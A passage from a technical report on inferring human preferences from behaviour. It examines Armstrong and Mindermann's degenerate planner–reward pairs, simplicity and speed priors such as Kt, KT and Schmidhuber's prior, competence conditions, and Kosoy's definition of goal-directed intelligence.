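The remaining step is Conjecture 9, that the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it is compatible with human judgements about rationality. They describe their arguments for the conjecture as "mostly qualitative" and point out that a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably solve the original problem, since an algorithm could then search for one.

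They first argue that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to account for how strong this bias is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also implies a regret for every situation, so it contains a complete map of where the person goes wrong and by how much. The maps implied by the degenerate pairs can be described very briefly, because the person never errs under $(p_\pi,0)$ or $(p_g,R_\pi)$, and errs by one point at every step under $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$.

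Detail of this kind makes the reasonable pair more complex only if the policy doesn't already determine that detail. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that human judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices contradict standard decision theory, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A reasonable pair would thus contain information about the judge as well as the person being judged.

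How many bits this adds depends on how independent the disagreements are. If there were a thousand complete schools of thought about human error, naming one would take only 10 bits. But if people could disagree independently about a thousand kinds of choice, recording one set of verdicts would take about 1,000 bits. The studies show that judgements vary, but not which of these cases is closer to the truth.

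Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann cite the long history of failed attempts as a sign, though explicitly not a proof, that there is no simple way to get from behaviour to a reasonable pair. Philosophers have proposed procedures such as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until they agree, but these remain underdefined and disputed. Economists have inferred preferences from choices by assuming rationality, which treats every failure as intended.

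Even a small difference in length would decide which pair the prior favours. Suppose that the shortest program for someone's policy has ten million bits, that a degenerate pair needs 100 more, and that the sensible pair needs 1,000 more because it also records which choices were mistakes. The sensible pair is less than 0.01 per cent longer than the degenerate pair, but the prior favours the degenerate pair by $2^{900}$ to one. The whole argument therefore depends on a difference in length that nobody has measured.

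### Why physics survives the same tie

Scientists also face hypotheses that fit every observation equally well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists reject the angels as an unnecessary complication, and no experiment will ever change the relative probability of the two theories. This is harmless, because anyone who used the angel theory to calculate the orbit of Mercury would get the same orbit.

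Two accounts of a person can be just as evenly matched while recommending opposite actions. In the discussion of the angel example, one reader described somebody who drinks a lot of coffee. An AI might infer that they would rather not drink it but can't wake up otherwise, and so help them cut down. But it could use the same kind of reasoning to infer that the person wants heroin and avoids it only by mistake. They have never tried it, but would behave as if they wanted it after trying it. Each theory includes its own account of the person's irrationality and fits everything they do.

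A physicist uses the whole theory to make predictions, so it doesn't matter how the theory divides into parts. The division does matter for an AI that learns values, because it keeps the reward function and discards the planner. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing preferences to people in order to predict them and doing so in order to satisfy them. Standard results on simplicity priors offer little help with dividing a hypothesis into parts. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* observes that most existing work on Kolmogorov complexity reveals little about the internal structure of the shortest description.

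Physics has the same problem if someone cares about the parts of a theory. An agent whose utility function includes the welfare of angels would act differently if it accepted the angel theory, and no experiment could determine whether it should. Most physicists can treat this as a curiosity, but an AI that infers values faces it routinely.

### The choice of programming language

Complexity depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their informal result is false in some languages. A designer could avoid the problem by building a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair has an extremely long description, but the designer would already need to know the sensible pair to build it.

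A less blatant choice would be a language with short built-in words for forgetting, temptation and wishful thinking, and none for "return this policy whatever the input". Explanations that use familiar human failings would then be short. Such a language might give good results, but that would be because its designers had built their views about human error into the vocabulary. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, meaning that they determine what counts as a goal or an error and cannot be learned by observing behaviour. The theory of complexity doesn't currently offer a neutral choice of language, because what makes a language "reasonable" is an open problem there.

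### Could the sensible pair be the simplest?

A critic of the paper accepted the theorems but rejected Conjecture 9, suggesting that the shortest program for a person's policy might run their real planner on their real reward function. Every degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a little extra code, so it would be slightly longer. This is consistent with Proposition 7, and a simplicity prior would then select the right pair.

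The critic found the three arguments for the conjecture weak. A sensible pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, since human behaviour is itself very complex. The pair can also contain more information than the policy without its shortest description being longer, because every way of generating a policy contains information that the policy alone does not. Centuries of failed attempts are weak evidence, since physicists haven't finished either. The critic also argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning, if it worked, would seem to undermine simplicity in science as well, because the history of the universe also has degenerate explanations, such as an empty starting point with a law that lists everything that will ever happen.

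Armstrong replied that physicists want to know what will happen, and that the equivalent task for a person is to work out their policy, which a simplicity prior can do. The critic answered that scientists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and that a law which merely lists events predicts the same events whatever the circumstances. This is a fair point about physics, but it supports the critic's case about people less, because a complete policy specifies what the commuter would do in every hypothetical situation without settling what she wants.

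Armstrong's main reply used the map of errors. Let $B$ be the function that gives the size of the person's error in every situation. A sensible pair determines both $\pi$ and $B$, so apart from a small constant it must be at least as complex as the two together. A standard identity breaks this up as

$$K(\pi,B)\approx K(\pi)+K(B\mid\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy and the last term is the number of extra bits needed to obtain $B$ from it. If that term is large, the sensible pair is well above the minimum and the degenerate pairs win. The critic objected that this assumes what it should prove. If $\pi^*$ already consists of the real planner and the real reward function, $B$ follows from it almost for free. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the errors, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it.

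That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. The instruction "Find the shortest program that produces this behaviour, and separate its two parts" is short, but nobody could carry it out because, as with AIXI-tl, there are far too many programs to check. Philosophers could therefore search for thousands of years without learning whether the last term is small.

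A better reason to doubt the critic's hypothesis is that people may not contain two such parts. Another participant in the discussion said they would be astonished if human behaviour really came from maximising a reward function in people's heads. The shortest program for a person might describe how a brain grows and learns, with no obvious line between goals and planning. The critic largely agreed, saying that the simplest account would probably have many components and that people would have to argue about which of them an AI should respect and which it should improve on. The critic also suspected that simplicity alone is insufficient and thought a prior that accounts for computing time was more promising. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that such priors face the same difficulty.

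So Conjecture 9 remains unproven, and the critic's alternative is possible. But a designer who relied on it would be betting that the shortest description of the human mind happens to divide the mind exactly where people would want.

### Counting what people say

Another suggestion was to change the meaning of "compatible". Armstrong and Mindermann require a pair to reproduce the person's policy. One could also require it to agree with what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising right now". This would rule out a pair with a reward of zero, which conflicts with almost everything people say about their desires.

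But what the commuter says is also part of her behaviour. The indifferent planner predicts that she will say she wants to get to work early, just as it predicts that she will take the river road. Her statement is evidence against the indifferent planner only if we assume the statement is true. Armstrong answered, much as Shah did in reply to a similar suggestion, that an observer needs an assumption about which statements to trust before speech can count as evidence of preference.

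The reader who made the suggestion also thought an observer could use facts about how a mind came into existence. An alien from this universe presumably evolved, and knowing how it evolved could make some goals more plausible than others. This evidence has an advantage over further observation because it comes from outside the record of behaviour. But the observer still has to link a mind's origin to its goals, and could easily choose the wrong link, for example by assuming that an evolved mind's goal is reproductive success.

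### Other obvious constraints

Some readers found the result less alarming because they had never expected simplicity alone to identify a person's reward function. One described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. A reward function of zero scores the two actions equally, and the negative of his real reward function scores the stabbing higher, so this one ordinary action seems enough to reject both. This suggests collecting many such examples and discarding every reward function that conflicts with them.

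Armstrong accepted that a couple of bits of information are enough to exclude the standard degenerate pairs, namely that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. He was concerned about the other pairs that remain. Suppose that designers require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out all three degenerate pairs. A new pair can meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner and zero reward in half of all situations, and the greedy planner with $R_\pi$ in the other half. The commuter would then want nothing on odd-numbered dates and exactly what she does on even ones. A similar pair can be constructed for each new restriction, and Armstrong thought that anyone who kept adding restrictions until only the right answer was left would in effect have written the answer by hand.

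A more specific weakness of the knife example is that it labels the person's action as one he wanted, and under $R_\pi$ people want every action they take, so no number of such examples can exclude $R_\pi$. The same reader proposed a scoring rule that gives a pair credit for predicting behaviour, gives extra credit if the reward function itself favours the actions people take, and penalises complexity, mainly in the reward function. The extra credit again favours $R_\pi$, so whether the rule rejects $R_\pi$ depends on how heavily it penalises a complicated reward function.

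Examples of mistakes are more useful. Suppose people label some of their past choices as errors and others as sound, in roughly equal numbers. Under $R_\pi$ nothing is an error, so a degenerate pair can match the labels only by including a list of them, which adds about one bit per label. A sensible pair predicts them without any extra bits. If the sensible pair is 900 bits longer than the degenerate one, as assumed earlier, 900 labels would make the two equally probable. Another twenty would favour the sensible pair by a million to one, and it would then generalise to unlabelled choices.

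Given these numbers, Armstrong's worry about having to write the whole answer by hand seems too pessimistic. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that fairly simple assumptions can single out a reasonable reward function. But the labels work because they contain judgements about which choices were mistakes. If people label a shared prejudice as sound, the prejudice will be part of what they want in the simplest pair that fits the labels.

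## Priors that penalise computation time

A simplicity prior depends on the length of a program in bits, but not on how long the program takes to run. This seems wrong for people, who answer most questions within seconds or minutes. For example, a commuter choosing between two roads cannot be using a planner that needs a century to decide, even if the planner has a short description.

Penalising computation time should also count against explanations that treat a person as a perfect planner and every bias as a goal. Suppose a chess player keeps losing pieces to traps that close five moves later. They may want to win but look only two moves ahead, or they may look six moves ahead and want to lose those pieces. By the earlier count for chess, the shallow planner checks 900 sequences and the deep one 729 million. A prior that halves a hypothesis's probability each time its running time doubles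 favours the shallow planner by 810,000 to one, even when both descriptions are equally short.

### Kt, KT and the speed prior

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, developed a measure called Kt in the early 1970s, although, as Allender recounts in *Ker-I Ko and the Study of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, its formal definition did not appear in a published article until 1984:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{d}\,\{|d|+\log t\}$$

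Here $d$ is a program that outputs $x$ in $t$ steps, $|d|$ is its length in bits, and the logarithm has base 2. Doubling the running time therefore adds the same penalty as lengthening the program by one bit. Increasing the running time from one second to 34 years adds only 30 bits.

The logarithm reflects the time it takes to search for programs. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a search that works in phases, where phase $i$ runs every program $p$ of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. A 10-bit program that needs 64 steps finishes in phase 16, which is also its Kt score ($10+6$). Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Kt measures, on a logarithmic scale, how long the search takes to find the program and run it.

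KT adds the time itself instead of its logarithm:

$$KT(x)=\min_{d}\,\{|d|+t\}$$

Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2002), in *Power from Random Strings*, describe the significant difference between the two measures as an exponential difference in the weight given to time. Under KT, a program receives a position $i$ and returns the $i$-th bit instead of writing out the whole object, and $t$ is the time allowed for one bit. A program can always store the object and look up the requested bit, so KT never exceeds the object's length by more than a small logarithmic term.

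Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, bases the speed prior on the postulate that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time $t$ is at most inversely proportional to $t$. A coin-tossing procedure then defines the prior. It chooses each new bit of a program by tossing a coin, and halves its time budget each time. When the budget runs out, another toss determines whether the procedure doubles the budget or stops. The prior probability of some data is the probability that the procedure's output begins with those data.

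To produce a particular program of $l$ bits, the procedure needs $l$ tosses to come out right, which has probability $2^{-l}$. It also needs enough doublings to make up for $l$ halvings and still run for $t$ steps, which has a probability of roughly $2^{-l}/t$. The product is $2^{-2l}/t$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that Schmidhuber's prior equals a sum of such terms, up to a constant factor. They also define a variant that charges for length only once:

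$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sums run over all programs whose output begins with $x$. Both priors penalise each doubling of time by one bit, as Kt does, but Schmidhuber's penalises each bit of program length by two bits.

### A planner and a table

Suppose someone can face $2^{20}$ situations, about a million, and answers yes or no in each. One program that reproduces the answers consists of a planner and a utility function. It is 1,000 bits long and searches for $2^{30}$ steps before each answer, which takes about a second at a billion steps per second. Another is a table with one bit for each situation. Looking up an answer takes 20 steps, because each step halves the part of the table that could contain it.

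The table below shows how many bits each measure charges for the two programs. A lower score means a higher prior probability.

| Measure | Charge | Planner and utility function | Table of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | length | 1,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Kt | length + log time | 1,030 | about 1,048,580 |
| Speed prior | 2 × length + log time | 2,030 | about 2,097,156 |
| KT | length + time | 1,073,742,824 | 1,048,596 |

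Kt favours the planner by about a million bits, and KT favours the table by about a billion. The person's answers do not help to choose between the two programs, because both reproduce every answer.

An AI that picked the table would learn nothing useful about what the person wants. It could treat the table as the planner, which gives the indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or as the reward function, which implies that the person wanted every answer they gave.

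### What could set the price of time

KT adds one bit per step, but nothing about people makes that the right rate. If a designer instead adds $\lambda$ bits per step, the planner's score is $1{,}000+2^{30}\lambda$ and the table's is $2^{20}+20\lambda$. The planner has the lower score only when $\lambda$ is below about 1/1,025.

Changing the machine can have the same effect as changing the penalty on computation time. Suppose a new machine does 2,048 of the old steps in one step. The planner now needs $2^{19}$ steps, so its KT score falls to 525,288, about half the table's score. Its Kt score falls by only 11 bits. Kt is therefore much less sensitive to what counts as a step, which is a good reason to prefer it, but one bit per doubling of computation time may still be the wrong penalty for a hypothesis about a person.

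A designer could instead set a hard time limit and rank the programs that meet it by length alone. A limit of $2^{30}$ steps would favour the planner, while a limit of a million steps would exclude the planner but not the table. Allender notes that scores under a fixed limit can also vary a lot with the choice of machine. The limited amount of computation neurons can do per second might justify some limit, but that limit wouldn't determine how to trade time against length among the programs that meet it.

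An observer can measure a person's response times, but they don't determine how many bits of description length should count as much as a second of computation. A lookup table could also store the response times as extra entries and return them with the answers, without taking that long to run. A prior that simply penalises computation time would even give higher probability to programs that run much faster than the person does.

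*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* originally justified the speed prior by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes and is less likely to run a computation the more resources it needs. This argument is not about human thought. Resource-rational analysis does penalise human thinking time, but converting that penalty into the probability of a whole hypothesis would need another assumption.

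### The indifferent planner costs no extra time

Armstrong and Mindermann consider in an appendix whether a time penalty would fix the simplicity prior. They suggest that it might count against one of their degenerate pairs, the greedy planner $p_g$ with the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to whatever the person does. The greedy planner chooses an action by evaluating the reward of every available action, and evaluating $R_\pi$ requires running the person's entire policy to check whether the action matches. With 64 possible actions, the pair runs the policy 64 times per decision.

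They extend Kt to pairs by adding up the lengths of two programs, one for the planner and one for the reward function, and charging for the time the two take together. In the notation used above, this is

$$Kt(p,R)=\min_{d_p,\,d_R}\{|d_p|+|d_R|+\log t\},$$

where $d_p$ is the planner's program, $d_R$ is the reward's program, and $t$ is the time $d_p$ takes when it uses $d_R$. Their version of KT replaces $\log t$ with $t$. Proposition 10, whose proof they only sketch, extends their earlier result about degenerate pairs to both measures.

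The pair $(p_\pi,0)$ takes only as long to run as the policy itself, because the program for a reward of zero is very short and the indifferent planner does not use the reward.

Penalising computation time cannot favour a sensible pair much over the degenerate pair, which has an indifferent planner and a reward of zero. The conversion described earlier turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one by copying its whole computation and adding almost no steps, so the degenerate pair is almost as fast. The only difference is that the AI no longer treats the utility function inside that computation as what the person wants.

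This works whichever program has the lowest score. In the example above, the indifferent planner can use the 1,000-bit search under Kt and the table under KT.

### Planners that read the reward's source code

Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the greedy pair's repeated runs of the policy by letting planners receive a reward function's source code, not just the numbers it returns, and then writing two wrapper programs.

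Let $\alpha_\pi$ be a program for the person's policy. The wrapper $W$ turns it into $W(\alpha_\pi)$, a program for $R_\pi$ that takes a state and an action, runs $\alpha_\pi$ on the state, and returns 1 if the result is that action and 0 otherwise. The other wrapper, $W'$, goes around the greedy planner. When it receives a reward program, it checks whether the program has the form $W(\alpha)$ for some $\alpha$. If so, it runs $\alpha$ once and outputs the result. Otherwise it runs the greedy planner.

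In the commuter's case, the ordinary greedy planner goes through 64 actions and checks whether each is the one she would take. The wrapped planner detects from the code that the reward only checks for her own choice, so it computes that choice once and returns it. Both planners return the same action for every reward function, so mathematically they are the same planner. The wrapped pair is only slightly longer and slower than the policy, and the anti-greedy pair can use the same trick.

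Allowing a planner to read the reward function's source code is a substantial assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann otherwise define a planner as a function of the reward function, so it gives the same output for any two reward programs that return the same numbers. But a penalty on computation time applies to programs, so the designer has to decide what a planner's program may inspect. Observing people doesn't settle this, and a designer could forbid planners to read the code.

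How much that would achieve depends on the measure. Under Kt, running the policy 64 times adds only $\log 64 = 6$ bits, which hardly matters if, as in the earlier example, the sensible pair is 900 bits longer than the degenerate one. Under KT, if the policy takes $2^{30}$ steps, the 63 extra runs add about 68 billion bits.

The penalty also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose the person writes a message of 100 characters from an alphabet of 27 (the letters and a space). If the whole message is one action, checking all $27^{100}$ possible messages would add a penalty of about 475 bits under Kt. If each character is a separate action, the greedy planner checks only 27 options at a time, and the penalty is under 5 bits.

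Even without access to source code, a reward program may be able to get around the ban by storing the result of its last calculation. It then needs to run the policy only once per state and compare the stored answer with each of the 64 actions. To exclude the greedy pair, a designer would also have to forbid this kind of memory.

The trick is less secure under KT than under Kt, because KT penalises small slowdowns much more heavily. If the wrapped planner runs the policy's code 1 per cent more slowly than the policy runs alone, this adds about 0.01 bits under Kt. For a policy that takes $2^{30}$ steps, the same slowdown adds about 11 million bits under KT. Armstrong and Mindermann's sketch describes the wrapped programs as only slightly slower, but even a slight slowdown may be too much under KT. This problem affects only the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The pair with a reward of zero needs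 no access to source code, so it still works under KT.

Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that they limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that limiting the reward function does not rule out $(p_\pi,0)$, whose reward is as simple as possible, and that limiting the planner does not rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose planners are about as simple as planners can be.

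### Which explanations become less probable

A time penalty is effective against explanations that require a lot of unnecessary calculation. In the earlier example, a person gave eleven right answers and nine wrong ones to twenty hard questions. A simplicity prior could not separate a guesser from an exact planner whose goal was to get those nine questions wrong. But the planner has to work out each correct answer before it can deliberately give a wrong one. If this takes $2^{40}$ steps and guessing takes almost none, Kt favours the guesser by about a trillion to one.

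However, another utility function produces the same answers without the calculation. The person may want to say "even" to the third question, rather than to get it wrong. A list of twenty desired words takes 20 bits, the same as a list of which questions the person wanted to get right or wrong. A planner can follow the list of words immediately, so this explanation again ties with the guesser.

Schmidhuber's prior penalises program length twice, which can break this tie. The guesser's likelihood is still $2^{-20}$, but the list's length penalty is now a factor of $2^{-40}$, so the twenty answers favour guessing by about a million to one. This improvement comes from the length penalty rather than the time penalty, and the doubled length penalty makes the AI slower to recognise real preferences that follow no pattern. If a listener's liking for each of many songs takes one bit to describe,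 the AI needs more than two consistent choices per song before it stops treating those likings as chance. The tie returns if the random guesses count as program bits, as they do in Schmidhuber's own formulation, because each guess then carries a two-bit penalty as well.

More observation can widen the gap between fast and slow explanations. Filan and colleagues show that, under their variant, programs whose running time grows faster than some known program's contribute a vanishing share of the total as the data grow. Schmidhuber had shown the same for the original. Suppose one explanation takes $n$ steps to generate a person's first $n$ choices and another takes $n^2$. By the millionth choice, the slower one's weight has fallen by a factor of a million relative to the faster one's. The greedy pair with 64 actions does not keep losing weight this way, because it takes at most 64 times as long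 as the policy, however many choices the AI observes.

Filan and colleagues also prove that when their variant predicts a sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the length. The same holds for Schmidhuber's prior, though Filan and colleagues suspect that it lacks a comparable guarantee for random sequences. These results concern only prediction, which an AI can do well without knowing which part of the program is the goal.

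The guarantee also implies that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, an equally fast program could always output the bit to which the prior assigns lower probability. The prior would then predict every bit of this sequence wrongly, but the guarantee requires it to make few errors. For Schmidhuber's prior, the running time of the general algorithm given by Filan and colleagues roughly quadruples with each additional bit of data. This makes it too slow for a person's full record of choices, although it is much faster on data that a fast program can generate.

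A time penalty also doesn't separate opposite goals. Proposition 10 does not cover them, but reversing the signs need not take any time. The traffic engineer's program searches for the smallest number of minutes, and it runs for the same number of steps whether the AI interprets the minutes as negative or positive reward. In the foot example, the perverse planner can be as fast as the bounded one, since it makes the same comparison on easy questions and chooses the other option. The penalty then leaves the odds between the two planners at 50 to 1, or whatever they were without it.

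Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that similar tricks would work against many other measures, and conclude that no form of simplicity seems sufficient. They have not proved this for every measure, but the argument about copying a program applies whenever a score depends only on a pair's total length and running time. The indifferent planner can run the same computation as the sensible pair and get nearly the same score, although it would act the same way if the person wanted the opposite. To penalise it, a prior has to depend on how well the planner's actions serve the utility function.

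## What "approximately correct" can mean for a planner

The commenter who proposed the joint prior wanted it to favour fast, "approximately correct" planners, but did not define "approximately correct". In a discussion of Armstrong's argument about simplicity, another commenter suggested that in a reasonable explanation of a person, the person's policy should do much better than random at the supposed utility function, and the planner should be quick to compute. This commenter could think of no totally unreasonable pair of planner and utility function, of similar complexity, that met both conditions.

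A penalty on computation time rules out few of the wrong pairs by itself, so the competence condition has to rule out most of them. Competence depends on how well a pair's planner and utility function fit together, which neither length nor running time measures. A utility function of zero gives every policy the same score, so no policy can beat random, and the pair with the indifferent planner fails the condition. Competence also separates a sensible pair from its negation. If the commuter's driving scores far above random assuming she wants short drives, it scores far below random assuming she wants long ones.

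### Counting competence in bits

One way to measure "much better than random" is by the share of random policies that do at least as well as the person. If one random policy in 1,024 does, the person shows 10 bits of competence. *PreDCA*, an overview of alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's protocol, uses a similar share to weight utility functions, making a utility function more probable when fewer random policies do as well on it as the agent. A reader noticed that the overview had the inequality backwards, which made an agent's real goal improbable because the agent was good at it. The mistake came from converting Kosoy's losses, which an agent tries to minimise, into utilities.

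Suppose someone answers twenty yes-or-no questions and gets eighteen right. If they wanted to be right every time, 211 of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers do at least as well, so they show 12.3 bits of competence. Another explanation is that they wanted to be right on those eighteen questions and wrong on the other two. Only one set of answers does that well, so under this explanation they show the full 20 bits. But the utility function then has to specify the exceptions, which takes about 12 bits: 4.4 for how many there are, if every number from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and 7.6 for which two.

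If the bits of competence are added to a simplicity prior that penalises the total length of the pair, the rival explanation wins. The ordinary explanation needs the same 12 bits in its planner, to specify which answers were mistakes, that the rival needs in its utility function. The lengths cancel, and the rival's 7.7 extra bits of competence make it about 200 times more probable. If the prior penalises only the length of the utility function, the ordinary explanation leads by 4.2 bits, or 19 to 1. To avoid rewarding the AI for reinterpreting mistakes as goals, a prior that rewards competence therefore has to penalise information in the utility function more heavily than information in the planner.

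Even the heavier penalty fails when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose someone makes 2,000 decisions that affect their health and picks the healthier option in all of them except 200, when they smoke a cigarette. A utility function that favours health except for cigarettes gets about 930 more bits of competence than one that always favours health. Describing the exception takes far fewer bits, so the AI concludes that the person wants to smoke and becomes more certain with each further cigarette. The competence condition handles scattered mistakes well, but it treats an addiction as a goal, much as noisy rationality does.

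### Competence at one goal or at many

The condition concerns only the utility function that the AI infers. But a planner accepts any utility function, so we can also ask how competent it would be with other ones. For example, a planner could return the commuter's actual driving if she wants speed and random driving if she wants anything else. It would be competent at the inferred goal, but it would do no real planning. Requiring competence across many utility functions would exclude it.

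This stronger requirement is harder to justify for people, who may plan holidays well and retirement badly. It is also hard to test, because even the complete lookup table in Christiano's easy goal inference problem covers only what the commuter does with the goals she has or would come to have. Experimenters can assign a goal, for instance by asking a chess player to lose on purpose, but they must then assume that the player adopts it.

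*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes the Legg–Hutter metric, a proposed measure of an artificial agent's general competence. It is the agent's expected utility across environments drawn from a simplicity-weighted distribution. In the original version, the agent receives its utility from the environment through a special channel, and AIXI gets the highest possible score. One flaw is that the metric places no limit on computation, so an agent can score well even if no computer could run it. Kosoy points out another flaw, which is that the choice of programming language can change the scores radically. In some languages, AIXI repeats a single action forever because it expects any other action to trap it in a terrible state. The more important problem for value learning is that the metric measures how well an agent pursues the goals it receives, and an observer can't read a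 person's goals from a channel.

### Seven explanations and four tests

The table below applies four tests to the main explanations of a person's behaviour. The analysis is original to this report, and the verdicts follow from how each pair is constructed. "Competent" means that the person's policy scores much higher than a random policy on the utility function in that row.

| Explanation | Simple utility function | Simple planner | Fast | Competent |
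|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pair $(p,R)$ | Perhaps | No, it contains the person's biases | Yes | Usually |
| Its negation $(-p,-R)$ | Perhaps | No | Yes | No |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward $(p_\pi,0)$ | Yes | No, it contains the whole policy | Yes | No |
| Greedy planner $(p_g,R_\pi)$ | No, it contains the whole policy | Yes | Mostly | Yes, perfectly |
| Anti-greedy planner $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$ | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
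| Exact planner, tailor-made utility function | No | Yes | Often not | Yes, perfectly |
| Instrumental subgoal | Yes | No, it treats other desires as errors | Yes | Usually |

Requiring competence eliminates three of the seven, and requiring a simple utility function eliminates the greedy planner and the exact planner. The second requirement also eliminates Armstrong's mixed pair, in which the commuter wants nothing on odd dates and wants to do exactly what she does on even dates, because its utility function has to contain half of her policy.

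The reasonable pair and the instrumental subgoal remain. An instrumental subgoal is something, such as money, that people pursue because it helps them get other things. The commenter who suggested the two conditions later added that a search for simple utility functions and effective planners tends to find subgoals like these, and gave maximising entropy as an example. Almost everything people do, from digesting food to driving, raises entropy by turning concentrated energy into waste heat. "Raise entropy" is also much shorter than any plausible description of what people want. An AI that adopted it as a goal would have reason to burn down people's houses, because fire raises entropy too.

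The commuter has never burned down her house, although doing so would raise entropy, and this is evidence that raising entropy is not her goal. Suppose her real utility function takes 1,000 bits more to describe than "raise entropy". If "much better than random" is only a threshold, both utility functions pass and the shorter one wins. If each bit of competence instead offsets one bit of description, the real one wins once her behaviour shows more than 1,000 extra bits of competence at it. The chances to start fires that she passes up over a lifetime could easily provide those bits. Money is a more dangerous subgoal than entropy because people pass up fewer chances to get it, so evidence against it accumulates more slowly.

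### Doing worse than random

Another participant asked what an AI should conclude if human actions, through effects that nobody yet understands, make a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. Under the competence condition, the AI would have to infer that people want the dystopia. The reader who had proposed obvious constraints like this conceded that people may already be doing something similar by trying to develop an AI that could turn out hostile.

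A better version of the condition judges people by what they believe their actions will achieve. For example, a patient who is 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works takes a homeopathic pill. The pill does nothing for their health, but taking it is a good way to get well given what they believe. An AI that recognises this can give them the conventional pill instead.

However, allowing false beliefs gives the AI another way to contrive explanations. It could suppose that the commuter believes something terrible will happen if she ever departs from her routine. Her behaviour would then be a perfectly competent way to pursue almost any goal. The prior has to penalise strange beliefs for the same reason it has to penalise strange utility functions.

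### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's definition of *goal-directed intelligence* includes both penalties. It asks how much harder it is to achieve what an agent achieves than to describe what the agent wants and believes. The agent's beliefs about its environment form a probability distribution $\zeta$, and $\zeta_0$ is a reference distribution that gives simpler environments more weight. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and beliefs $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$, by that utility function and those beliefs, satisfies

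$$C(\pi')\ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0\|\zeta)+C(U)+g.$$

Here $C$ measures complexity, and the relative entropy $D_{KL}(\zeta_0\|\zeta)$ measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from the reference distribution.

Kosoy first defined $C$ to include computation. A program writes out a circuit, which then carries out the policy, and $C$ is a weighted sum of the program's length, the logarithms of the time that the two stages take, and the memory they use. With length alone, the definition seemed to fail, because "the best policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" takes hardly longer to describe than $U$ and $\zeta$. Kosoy later found that a version with plain Kolmogorov complexity also works if the reference distribution is Solomonoff's, which no computer can calculate. The best policy under such beliefs can also be uncomputable, in which case no program matches it.

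Suppose the simplest policy that wins as often as a certain chess player has a complexity of 1,000,000. Wanting to win has a complexity of 1,000, and her beliefs about her opponents add 2,000. Her $g$ relative to that goal and those beliefs is then 997,000, which is high because her goal is a very compact explanation of results that are hard to achieve.

The same player can also be explained with $R_\pi$, which rewards her for making exactly the moves she makes. Her full policy, quirks included, might have a complexity of 1,200,000. No other policy scores as well under $R_\pi$, so the left side of the inequality is 1,200,000. But $R_\pi$ has to contain the policy, so $C(U)$ is also about 1,200,000 and $g$ is close to zero. Contrived beliefs fail in the same way, because a belief that every departure from her policy ends in disaster also has to contain the policy. With a utility function of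 zero, the simplest policy does as well as hers, so $g$ is again close to zero. The negation of a sensible goal does no better, because if she wanted to lose, a trivial policy that resigns every game would serve that goal better than her own play does.

A reader doubted that a policy could ever be much more complex than its utility function, since a short wrapper can turn any policy into a reward function. Kosoy replied that this is true of the wrapped reward function, which therefore gets a $g$ near zero, but that other utility functions can be far simpler than the policies that pursue them. The definition is meant to identify these simpler functions.

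This improves on the simplicity prior because it gives a principled reason to reject $R_\pi$. But it does not separate habits from goals any better than the count in bits did. Adding "and smoke" to a utility function makes it only slightly more complex, and can make the smoker's behaviour harder for a simple policy to match. An agent also counts as intelligent under this definition if there is just one suitable pair of goal and beliefs, and several very different pairs might qualify.

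Kosoy conjectured that this second problem goes away for sufficiently intelligent agents, which would have well-defined beliefs and utility functions. Formally, the conjecture is that, given a goal $U$, beliefs $\zeta$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, there is some threshold for $g$ that makes rival explanations nearly harmless. If an agent reaches that threshold relative to both $(U,\zeta)$ and a rival pair $(\tilde U,\tilde\zeta)$, then the best policy for the rival pair loses at most $\epsilon$ when judged by $(U,\zeta)$. An AI that picked the wrong explanation would therefore still do almost exactly what the agent wanted.

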